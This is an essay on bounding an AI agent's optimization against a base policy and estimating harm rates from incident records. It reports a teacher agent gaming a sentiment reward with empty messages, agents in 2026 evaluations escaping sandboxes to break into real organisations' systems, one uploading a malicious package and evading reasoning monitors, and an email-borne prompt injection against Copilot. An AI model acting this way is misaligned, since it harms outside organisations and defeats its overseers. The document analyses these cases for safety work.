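For the 100 decisions above, the whole-run account allows 6.6 bits in total. The per-decision account allows 6.6 bits at every decision, or 664 in total, because a risk of one in a million, multiplied by 100 at each of 100 decisions, also adds up to 1%. The difference comes entirely from h_t. The whole-run account covers harm that the agent builds up over all 100 decisions, while the per-decision account assumes that h_t is right at each decision, including in situations that arose only because the agent steered towards them.

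Suppose engineers switch off backups in one action out of 1,000, perhaps for maintenance. With backups off, they delete live data in one action out of 1,000. They would then destroy data beyond recovery in about one in a million pairs of decisions. A limit of 3 bits per decision lets an agent be up to eight times as likely as the engineers to take each step, which raises the risk to as much as 64 in a million. A company that kept using a base rate of one in a million for each decision would have recorded 8 in a million twice, or 16 in a million in total.

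The per-decision account is still valid here if the company uses it properly. Once backups are off, h_t is one in 1,000, and the next decision at 3 bits uses up 0.8%, nearly all of the company's allowance for harm. The company would then tighten the limit at once or turn the backups on again, but only if it notices that they are off and understands why that matters. Records of engineers at work give a harm rate averaged over the situations that engineers get into, and a system selected for high scores may spend its time in different ones. The whole-run account gives the right answer, 6 bits and a factor of 64, even if nobody thinks about backups.

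A company can also combine the accounts by counting bits within a repair ticket and adding up harm across tickets. Suppose each ticket has 20 actions and a base harm probability of 20 in a million. With 3 bits per ticket, that probability rises to at most 160 in a million, so a 1% limit on the total allows 62 tickets. That is about 1,240 actions, nearly as many as the per-decision account allows at 3 bits per action, but with a twentieth of the selection. In exchange for less selection, the limit covers any harm that the agent builds up over several actions within one ticket. It covers harm that carries over between tickets only if the company correctly judges the state that earlier tickets left behind.

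The per-decision account seems good enough for harms that a single action causes largely on its own, such as sending a rude email. For an agent that can change its own working conditions, the combined account seems to be the minimum.

### Why advanced composition doesn't help

Since 6.6 bits is so little, an operator will naturally want the savings that privacy analysts get from advanced composition, but applying it here has two problems.

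The first is δ, which adds directly to the probability of harm. A privacy analyst picks δ by comparing it with the number of people in the database, but an operator has to compare it with the probability of harm the company tolerates. If the company accepts a 1% chance of losing data, a δ of one in a million is negligible. If the harm is much worse and the company accepts only a one-in-a-million chance, the same δ uses up the whole limit and leaves no room for any selection. The theorem leaves open which runs fall under δ, so an operator has to assume that they are the harmful ones.

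When δ is small enough, the savings can be real for some kinds of system. Suppose each decision changes the probability of every action by a factor of at most e^0.1, up or down. If the total change is limited to a factor of 100 and δ is 0.1%, plain summing allows 46 decisions, and the formula of Whitehouse and colleagues allows 112.

A quantilizer isn't that kind of system, because its log ratio never goes down. Leaving ties aside, it rises by the full log(1/q) at every decision. A quantilizer also doesn't meet the theorem's condition, which limits the ratio in both directions.

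An operator who used the formula anyway could do great damage. For a quantilizer, 0.1 on the natural-log scale means discarding the lowest-scoring 9.5% of options. After 112 such decisions, it could produce only runs that together have a probability of about one in 73,000 under the base distribution, so a harm with a base probability of one in 10,000 could become certain.

The degenerate procedures that Regehr and colleagues exclude from their theorem behave in the same way, since their loss takes only one finite value. Their example always outputs 0 on one database, and outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability on the other. A quantilizer that keeps the better of two equally likely actions differs from its base distribution in the same way, so the case that privacy researchers can ignore is the standard one in optimization.

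Best-of-N differs slightly because its ratio varies. With N = 8 and no ties, the log ratio averages about 1.7 bits, against the cap of 3. But the average grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and the difference is too small to matter when the total is 6.6 bits. Two decisions at best-of-8 can raise the probability of a one-in-10,000 harm to at most 0.64%. A third can raise it to about 3.3% if the harmful runs score highest at every step. That is less than the 5.1% from plain summing, but more than three times what the company tolerates.

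### Limits on average divergence

An operator can also keep a running total of KL divergence, because the divergence for a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each decision. But a limit on it protects poorly against rare harms, as the earlier example of the data-wiping agent showed, and a short calculation gives the worst case.

Suppose an event has probability p under the base distribution and the agent raises it to x. If the agent keeps everything else in its usual proportions, the KL divergence is

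x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)),

and no other way of raising the event to x costs less. Setting this equal to a limit and solving for x gives the worst that the limit allows. The table does this for an event with a base probability of one in a million, with limits in nats, the natural-log unit (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Limit | If it applies to the average (KL) | If it applies to the largest ratio |
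|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 1.01 in a million |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 nats | 76% | 2.2% |

If an optimized system's KL divergence from its baseline is limited to 0.1 nats, an event with a baseline probability of one in a million can become about 12,000 times as likely. If the limit of 0.1 nats instead applies to the largest log ratio between the two systems' output probabilities, the event can become at most about 1.1 times as likely.

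A KL limit rules out outcomes that are impossible under the base policy, because giving one any probability would make the divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues write in their introduction that the limit also keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy, but this is mostly false for outcomes that are merely rare. For a limit of 0.1 nats to keep an event below 0.1%, the event's base probability would have to be around one in 10^47.

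They are right, though, that some alternatives are worse. One is a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to the same event. A limit of 1% lets the probability of any harm rise by up to one percentage point, however rare the harm was. In the privacy formula, this is a guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes reward under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those best for reward, even when the base is a perfect copy of a trusted human.

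### When the base distribution is itself a guess

The main argument of Cohen and colleagues affects both accounts. An operator trusts the engineers, but the agent samples from a model of them. Training makes the model unlikely to miss things that engineers do, but does much less to stop it from giving some probability to things they would never do.

Cohen and colleagues study this in an idealized imitator that uses Bayesian reasoning. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted humans behave, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates on the humans' recorded actions. Their proof goes roughly as follows:

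1. Pick a simple event E that has never happened, and a policy that gets nearly the highest possible reward.
2. For every hypothesis about the humans, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts the reward-maximizing policy.
3. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits Δ, which is small if E and the reward are simple to describe. Its weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
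4. The data can't separate the two, because they have made identical predictions so far.
5. When E happens, at least about a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's probability is on the reward-maximizing policy, and the agent can switch to it at a cost of about Δ bits.

The bound doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data only makes the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

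The theorem is stated for KL divergence, but a limit on the largest probability ratio has the same problem. If the imitator gives the reward-maximizing policy a 2^−Δ share of its probability, an agent that switches to that policy makes no behaviour more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so a whole-run limit of Δ bits or more can't prevent the switch. The inequality Q(H) ≤ 2^B · P(H) still holds, but P(H) is the imitator's probability of harm, which can be well above zero even if no engineer would ever take the harmful action.

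How much this matters depends on the size of the limit. A 6.6-bit total is probably far below Δ, since it's hard to describe an event, a reward and a switch between policies in so few bits. The 664 bits that the per-decision account allows may well be above Δ. That account remains valid only if h_t reflects the imitator's odd behaviour after E, and E is by definition a situation with no records.

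The theorem describes an idealized system that nobody can build, and Cohen and colleagues say that current models are too weak to show the failure in full. They also assume that getting nearly the highest reward is dangerous. This seems plausible for an agent that could seize control of its own reward, but much less plausible for one that sorts invoices.

### The silent teacher

To see whether a real model behaves in a similar way, Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and also served as the agent's base policy. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

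The researchers first tried the usual method, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each token's KL divergence, but they couldn't get it to work. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they made the penalty large enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. So they built the limit into the network, capping the agent's total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for the conversation.

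With 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. The agent used many of its nats on the first few empty messages. Continuing then took almost none, because a model that has seen several empty messages assigns high probability to more of them. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't make the conversation go silent every time, but it used nearly all of them trying and partly succeeded.

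Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of pairs and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82%.

Cohen and colleagues point out that e^10 is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a shy student with silence. The agent was probably much further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

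The result on conversation length is the most useful one for accounting. Making conversations longer while keeping the total divergence budget the same lowered the allowance per token, but the agent didn't behave more normally. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. The agent uses divergence once to switch to silence, and a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit from the switch. The paper concludes that developers should think about total divergence instead of divergence per token, which supports counting over whole runs.

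The experiment was small, with one task, one base model, three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned enough. The teacher's silence is rude but not dangerous. The researchers also acknowledge that silence's simplicity doesn't come from maximizing reward, so the experiment doesn't test that part of the theory. And 10 nats is loose compared with the 6.6 bits, or 4.6 nats, in the whole-run account. The experiment doesn't show what an agent would do under that tighter limit, or under a cap on the largest ratio.

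The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of hypotheses about the human that still look plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. If the true description of the human is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the human. A cap of B bits over this imitator is then also a cap of B bits over the human, and the operator can use the human's harm rate as P(H).

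The true description can drop out of the set with a probability, another δ, that the operator sets in advance and that has to be far below the tolerated harm. Lowering this δ means keeping more hypotheses, so the imitator asks for help more often. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. But nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might overlook the same possibility.

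## Revising the estimated harm rate from observed outcomes

Both accounts depend on a base harm probability, which the server company has so far only guessed to be one in a million. Under the per-decision account, it can revise that guess between decisions, usually by Bayesian updating. The company starts with a prior, which states how plausible it finds each possible rate. It multiplies each plausibility by the probability of the observed record if that rate were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled values are called the posterior.

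### Updating with a Beta prior

The most convenient prior for a rate of harm per decision is the Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). It gives a rate h a plausibility proportional to h^(α−1) · (1 − h)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). If k out of n decisions cause harm, the probability of that record is proportional to h^k · (1 − h)^(n−k). Multiplying the two expressions only changes the exponents, so the posterior is also a Beta distribution:

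Beta(α + k, β + n − k), with mean (α + k) / (α + β + n).

In effect, α is the number of harms seen so far and β is the number of decisions seen without harm. The mean is also the probability that the next decision causes the harm, given the outcomes observed, and this is the figure used in the per-decision account.

Suppose the company's prior is Beta(1, 999,999), with a mean of one in a million. It then checks a log of 100,000 commands typed by its engineers and finds that none destroyed data. The mean falls 9%, to 1/1,100,000. If the company wants to keep the harm per decision at 8 in a million, the limit can rise by log2(1.1), or 0.14 bits. A quantilizer could keep the top 11.4% of actions instead of the top 12.5%. Best-of-8 could not rise to best-of-9, which needs another 0.17 bits.

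If one of the 100,000 commands had destroyed data, the mean would be 2/1,100,000, or 1.8 times the old one. That would reduce the optimization budget by 0.86 bits, and the company would have to switch from best-of-8 to best-of-4. It would then need another 900,000 commands with no data loss to bring the mean back to one in a million.

The agent's own deployment can't supply a record this long. Even if all 1,250 decisions the company can allow at 3 bits were clean, they would lower the mean by only about 0.1%. Evidence that can change the estimate noticeably has to come from elsewhere, such as the engineers' logs or rehearsals on a copy of the servers.

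Some harms can't be tied to a single decision. If the agent leaves a port open, an intruder could come through it on any night for months. The company can estimate a rate λ per unit of time with a Gamma prior, assuming that events arrive independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process). The prior Gamma(α, β) has a mean of α/β, and after k events in an exposure time T it becomes Gamma(α + k, β + T). A company that expects one intrusion in 10,000 server-days might start with Gamma(1, 10,000). After 50 servers run for 20 days (1,000 server-days) without an intrusion, the mean falls to one in 11,000. For rare harms, the Beta and Gamma forms give almost the same numbers, but exposure in the Gamma form doesn't have to be a whole number, so an operator can give a doubtful record partial weight.

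### How far the prior decides the answer

The company can hold its estimate of one in a million firmly or loosely, so that mean alone doesn't determine the prior. The table shows the results of updating five priors on the same log, in harms per million decisions.

| Prior | Mean before | After 100,000 clean commands | After one harm in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.01, 9,999) | 1 | 0.09 | 9.2 |
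| Beta(1, 999,999) | 1 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Beta(10, 9,999,990) | 1 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 500,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 500,000 | 10 | 20 |

The first three priors have the same mean, but the clean log is worth 3.5 bits under the first, 0.14 under the second and 0.014 under the third. A company that wanted to loosen its limits could justify doing so by choosing its prior after reading the log.

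Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After the clean log, it gives a mean harm rate of about one in 100,000, 11 times the figure from Beta(1, 999,999). At 3 bits, the company could make 125 decisions within its 1% limit instead of 1,375. Statisticians also use Beta(0.5, 0.5) as a neutral prior, and it gives about half the flat prior's rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when an event has not yet happened. It recommends putting all the available information into the prior and being "candid" instead of conservative.

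It is hard to be candid about uncertainty with a Beta prior, because choosing its two parameters also fixes probabilities that nobody has examined. Beta(1, 999,999), for example, implies only about a one in 22,000 chance that the true rate is above one in 100,000. The company probably has no grounds for being that sure.

### The rule of three

An operator can also get a limit on the rate without a prior. If the true rate is h, then n independent decisions all pass without harm with probability (1 − h)^n. The operator can rule out every rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

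(1 − h)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small h, ln(1 − h) is almost exactly −h, so h ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this rule of three to doctors in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule for n above 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications.

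For 100,000 clean commands, the bound is 30 in a million, or 30 times the company's guess. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million clean commands. A 99% bound uses 4.6 in place of the 3, and a 95% bound after a single harm uses 4.7.

The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular rate is below 3/n. Reading it as that probability in effect assumes a flat prior, which gives almost the same bound.

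Unlike the advanced composition formula, the rule remains valid when the operator checks it after every decision. The bound is wrong only if a run without harm lasts longer than 3/h decisions, where h is the true harm rate, and the chance of that is 5% however often the operator checks. The operator loses this protection by restarting the count after each harm, because every restart is another chance for a long lucky run. Over twenty restarts, the chance of at least one false bound is about 64%.

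*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes two criticisms of the rule of three. First, its pessimism compounds when people combine bounds. Suppose a harm needs two independent failures, and each has a clean record of 1,000 trials. Multiplying the two bounds gives 9 in a million, while multiplying the flat-prior means gives 1 in a million. Second, people end up comparing figures produced by different methods. For example, if the agent has installed 300 security patches without breaking a server, the rule bounds the risk of the next one at 1%. Suppose the company's best estimate of the risk from leaving a server unpatched is 0.5%. The comparison seems to favour leaving it unpatched, but the flat-prior mean for the patch is only 0.33%, so the company could end up choosing the larger risk.

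### The worst prior that fits

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have the same difficulty, since most of their records contain no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed, starts from the limited claims that assessors are willing to make. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), an assessor is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure from some state is below 0.001. Many priors fit that claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the method as updating all of them and reporting the worst result.

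Suppose the company's engineers will sign one sentence: they are 90% confident that the base harm rate is at most one in a million. Call this rate ε. The worst case after n clean commands comes from the following prior:

1. The 90% sits exactly at ε, the worst place the sentence allows.
2. The other 10% sits at a single higher rate, y.
3. After n clean commands, the mean is [0.9 · ε(1 − ε)^n + 0.1 · y(1 − y)^n] / [0.9 · (1 − ε)^n + 0.1 · (1 − y)^n].
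4. The worst y is the one that makes this largest. A very high y would almost certainly have caused a harm already, and a y close to ε adds little, so the worst value is about 1/n above ε.

The result is close to ε + 0.039/n once n is in the hundreds or more.

| Clean base commands | Worst-case harm rate | Decisions at 3 bits within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 in a million | 31 |
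| 10,000 | 4.9 in a million | 253 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 in a million | 897 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.04 in a million | 1,202 |

The first thousand clean commands matter most because they rule out the very high harm rates included in the 10% of doubt. After that, the estimate approaches the one in a million that the engineers signed but never goes below it, however many clean commands follow. The company would therefore always get slightly fewer than the original 1,250 decisions at 3 bits, whereas the Beta prior let it loosen the limit a little further.

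To get a lower estimate, the engineers would have to make some claim about lower rates. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions work by Zhao and colleagues that starts with some confidence that the software has no faults. If the engineers could state that they were 90% sure the rate was exactly zero, the worst case would be 0.039/n, or 0.39 in a million after 100,000 clean commands. That confidence may be reasonable for a short program that many people have checked. It's hard to justify for a language model, which gives some probability to nearly anything it could write, unless a physical barrier such as an offline backup makes the harm impossible.

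After a single harm, the worst-case estimate is close to 1. The engineers' statement allows a prior that puts 90% of its probability on a harm rate of exactly zero, which the harm rules out. The remaining 10% could be on any rate, including one close to 1. The robot paper covers only the case of no catastrophic failures. A company that had just lost a customer's data would have to stop and get its engineers to agree on a more detailed statement. As such statements become more detailed, the conservative estimate approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

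These calculations also assume that each command is an independent trial. But if one backup setting protects every command in a server's log, 100,000 clean commands amount to a single test of that setting. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may not be independent.

### What the agent's own record measures

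An operator who watches the agent observes its harm rate r, but he needs the base rate h. A cap of b bits guarantees that r ≤ 2^b · h, so h is at least r/2^b. Harm by the agent is therefore evidence about the base rate. If the agent destroys data 8 times in a million decisions at 3 bits, the engineers who serve as the base must do so at least once in a million.

A clean record gives no upper bound on h, because the score may be filtering out harmful actions. Suppose the company's automated tests give destructive commands very low scores. Best-of-8 then picks one only if all eight proposals are bad, which almost never happens. The agent could go 100,000 decisions without harm even if one base action in a thousand were destructive. If the company then rewrote the tests, or used the agent on servers the tests didn't cover, the agent's harm rate could rise to eight in a thousand.

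The agent's record is useful while the score, the limit and the kind of work all stay the same. Then the company can put its Beta prior on r, update it directly, and count r against the budget for each decision without multiplying by eight. Deciding whether the record justifies a looser limit is harder and requires a test fixed in advance.

Best-of-8 also gives the company an easy way to estimate the base rate. If it keeps all eight proposals from each decision and tries them on a copy of the servers, 12,500 decisions provide 100,000 base draws. The draws still come from situations that the agent reached under selection, and the copy may not reproduce every failure that could happen on the real servers. Even so, they are probably much better evidence about the base rate than the outcomes of the winning proposals.

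### Harms that nobody has noticed yet

If people notice only a fraction d of harms, a decision with harm probability h causes a noticed harm with probability dh. The chance that n decisions all look clean is then (1 − dh)^n. For rare harms this is about e^(−ndh), the same as for nd decisions with perfect detection, so the rule of three's upper bound on h becomes 3/(nd). If the company would notice only one destroyed record in ten, its 100,000 clean commands count as 10,000. The mean of its Beta(1, 999,999) prior then falls by 1% instead of 9%, and the gain shrinks from 0.14 bits to 0.014.

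Poor detection doesn't weaken the evidence from a harm that someone notices. If the chance of detecting a harm, d, is one in ten, a single noticed harm nearly doubles the mean estimated harm rate, which lowers the optimization budget by 0.99 bits. An operator with bad monitoring should therefore give clean records little weight but incidents full weight.

Harms also take time to detect. Suppose they take 60 days on average, and an undetected harm is equally likely to be noticed on any given day. After t days the company would have noticed 1 − e^(−t/60) of them, which is 39% after a month. If its engineers type 1,000 commands a day, the last 30 days of commands with no known harm count as about 6,400 instead of 30,000, and the last 100 days count as about 51,000.

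Two disclosures in 2026 show how long harm can go unnoticed. The agents were being tested and had no optimization budgets, but nobody had looked closely at their records either. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the tests knew, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed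 to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

On 22 July, an analyst who counted all 141,006 runs as clean would have put the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at 21 in a million. The three incidents involved six runs, or 43 in a million. Four of the six were attempts at the same test and attacked the same company, so the runs also weren't independent.

Anthropic later reported that the July search had missed a set of transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on d, but four successes out of four are weak evidence. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, they're consistent with a search that misses up to 53% of incidents.

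Detection can also be worst for the harms that matter most. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the three incidents from July. They would have missed only the one that concerned Anthropic most, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The model had repeatedly described its environment as a simulation, so the monitor judged that it was doing no real harm. An operator who measures d on ordinary mistakes may get a value that is far too high for this kind of harm.

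The other disclosure concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a hearing in October that the breach might never have come to light without that email.

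The number of incidents was still uncertain in the autumn. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reported that OpenAI was reviewing agent tests as far back as November 2025. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described further cases, apparently involving OpenAI's agents, that outside researchers had found. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had acknowledged other activity in May and June without describing or counting it.

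Both companies found these cases because the Hugging Face attack prompted them to search. Until then, d was close to zero for runs of any age, so a smooth curve of detection over time would have been misleading. It seems safer to count a decision only after somebody has checked its record, and to weight it by how many harms that check would catch.

Better monitoring can shorten the delay. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. An operator who installs such monitoring can use the higher d for new decisions, but older decisions keep their low weight until someone goes back to check them.

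### Old outcomes and incomplete records

Even a perfectly checked record goes out of date as the company updates its models and gives the agent new tasks. A simple remedy is to multiply the weight of all past decisions by some factor, say 0.9, at the end of each month. If the company logs 10,000 clean commands a month, the total weight can never exceed 10,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 100,000. The rule of three then never gives an upper bound on the harm rate below 30 in a million, however many years the record covers. This is reasonable if the work changes that quickly, because the oldest commands involved different tasks.

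It's better to keep each harm at full weight until the company has found the cause and confirmed that it is gone. If the company discounts harms over time, as it does other evidence, an incident has 28% of its weight left after a year and 8% after two, so the limit loosens even if nobody has fixed anything.

A new model can change the harm rate abruptly. Anthropic recreated the situation behind the malicious package in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Mythos 5 also performed unusually badly on tests of related behaviour, so an operator who upgraded to it but still relied on the previous model's clean record would probably have set the rate too low. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulated results apply to the real world.

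To discount records properly, an operator has to know which system produced each outcome and what caused each harm, but incident records often omit this information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need: logs of the agent's prompts, reasoning and actions, the exact model and system version and its change history, and details of the tools the agent used. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely on news reports or voluntary submissions and don't contain these items. They also don't count the uses in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a harm rate from them.

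One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal private data. It isn't clear from public information whether the model failed to recognise the hidden instructions as an attack or recognised them and complied anyway. An operator deciding whether the harm should still count toward the estimated rate needs to know which happened, because a patch might fix one cause but not the other.

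Companies may also delete logs before anyone discovers the harm. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to store nothing for some customers. If a harm took 54 days to surface, as the Medicare breach did, logs kept for 30 days would already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that do risky work, such as making purchases from users' accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem. A company with an optimization budget should also log the limit in force at each decision and the proposals that the selection rejected, because it needs both to estimate the base rate from the agent's outcomes.

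## Judging whether a clean record says anything about the worst harms

A record can be clean simply because it is short, yet an estimate of the harm rate that falls with every clean decision can make any quiet deployment look like a reason to loosen the limit. Before loosening it, an operator should work out how likely the same clean record would have been if the harm rate were unacceptable. If it would still have been likely, the record is not a reason to loosen the limit.

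### The probability of a clean record

As in the rule of three, if each of n independent decisions causes the harm with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. Here np is the expected number of harms. A clean record is strong evidence that the rate is below p if np is 10, but if np is 0.01, the record would almost certainly be clean whether or not the hazard exists.

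Suppose he gives even odds that a hazard with rate p exists. A clean record of n decisions is certain if the hazard doesn't exist and has probability e^(−np) if it does. By Bayes' rule, his belief in the hazard after a clean record is e^(−np) / (e^(−np) + 1). The table shows the results for a million clean decisions.

| Hazard rate | Harms expected | Chance of a clean record | Belief in the hazard (50% before) |
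|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% | 47.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 99% | 49.75% |

The clean record practically rules out a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 decisions, but it is almost no evidence against one that occurs once in 100 million. Lowering the probability of the rarer hazard even to one in three would take 69 million clean decisions.

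The server company can apply the same test to its engineers' log of 100,000 clean commands. Suppose it wants to move from 3 bits to 6, and decides that the new limit would be unacceptable if the base harm rate were ten in a million. At that rate, the log would still be clean with probability e^(−1), or 37%. To reduce this probability to 1%, the company would need 460,000 clean commands. Only commands that someone has checked count, and they count for less if the check misses some harms.

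### Where the expected loss ends up

Averaging over hazards can hide how little a clean record shows about the worst harms. Suppose a vendor's agent works for many customers, and the vendor thinks each of two hazards has a 50% chance of being real. If the first is real, the agent loses a customer's work in one decision out of 100,000, at a cost of $1 million each time. If the second is real, the agent destroys a hospital's records in one decision out of 100 million, at a cost of $1 billion each time. Each hazard adds $5 to the expected loss per decision, for a total of $10.

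After a million clean decisions, the lost-work hazard adds about a twentieth of a cent to the expected loss, and the hospital hazard adds $4.98. The expected loss has halved, and more than 99.9% of the remainder comes from the hospital hazard, which the record couldn't test. If the vendor loosens the limit by 1 bit in response, each hazard can become twice as likely. The total would then return to about $9.95, which looks no worse than at launch, but the expected loss from destroyed hospital records would have doubled.

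### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem when software took over tasks such as flying aircraft. Civil airliners were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements like this led them to write their best-known paper, on whether anyone could ever show that software met them.

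*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) assumes that failures arrive at a steady but unknown rate λ, so the chance of t₀ hours without failure is e^(−λt₀). If an observer starts out treating every rate as equally plausible and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so after any clean period the observer has only even odds of another clean period of the same length. To have even odds of a billion clean hours, the observer must first see a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years.

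Starting with a stronger belief that a system is reliable helps only if that belief is already nearly as strong as the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who, after a thousand hours of testing without failure, wants to give a system even odds of running for a million hours without failure. In their least demanding example, he has to give the million hours a 45.8% probability before the test begins, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

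A good history with similar products adds little more. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its uses, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An AI company with ten safe releases could therefore claim a probability of about 92% that the eleventh will be safe, assuming that the releases are comparable.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. On average, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

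Butler and Finelli also checked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and projecting the improvement forward. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of the failure rates and extended it to the reliability they needed. Even if the trend held that far, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

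Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on such extreme claims. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could claim that safety-critical software had a failure probability below one in 10,000 for each time it had to act. The server company could adopt a similar floor for its agent and keep an offline backup. If the backup fails once in 1,000 restores, the two together lose data in one decision out of ten million, but only if they fail independently, which Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming. Versions of the same program written by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because inputs that are hard for one team are hard for the others.

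### Driverless cars

Cars are a better test case than aircraft because human drivers crash often enough to provide a measured standard. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show how they compare with it. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives three of the report's distances and the time 100 cars would need to cover each one, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

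| To show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than the human one, given no events at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
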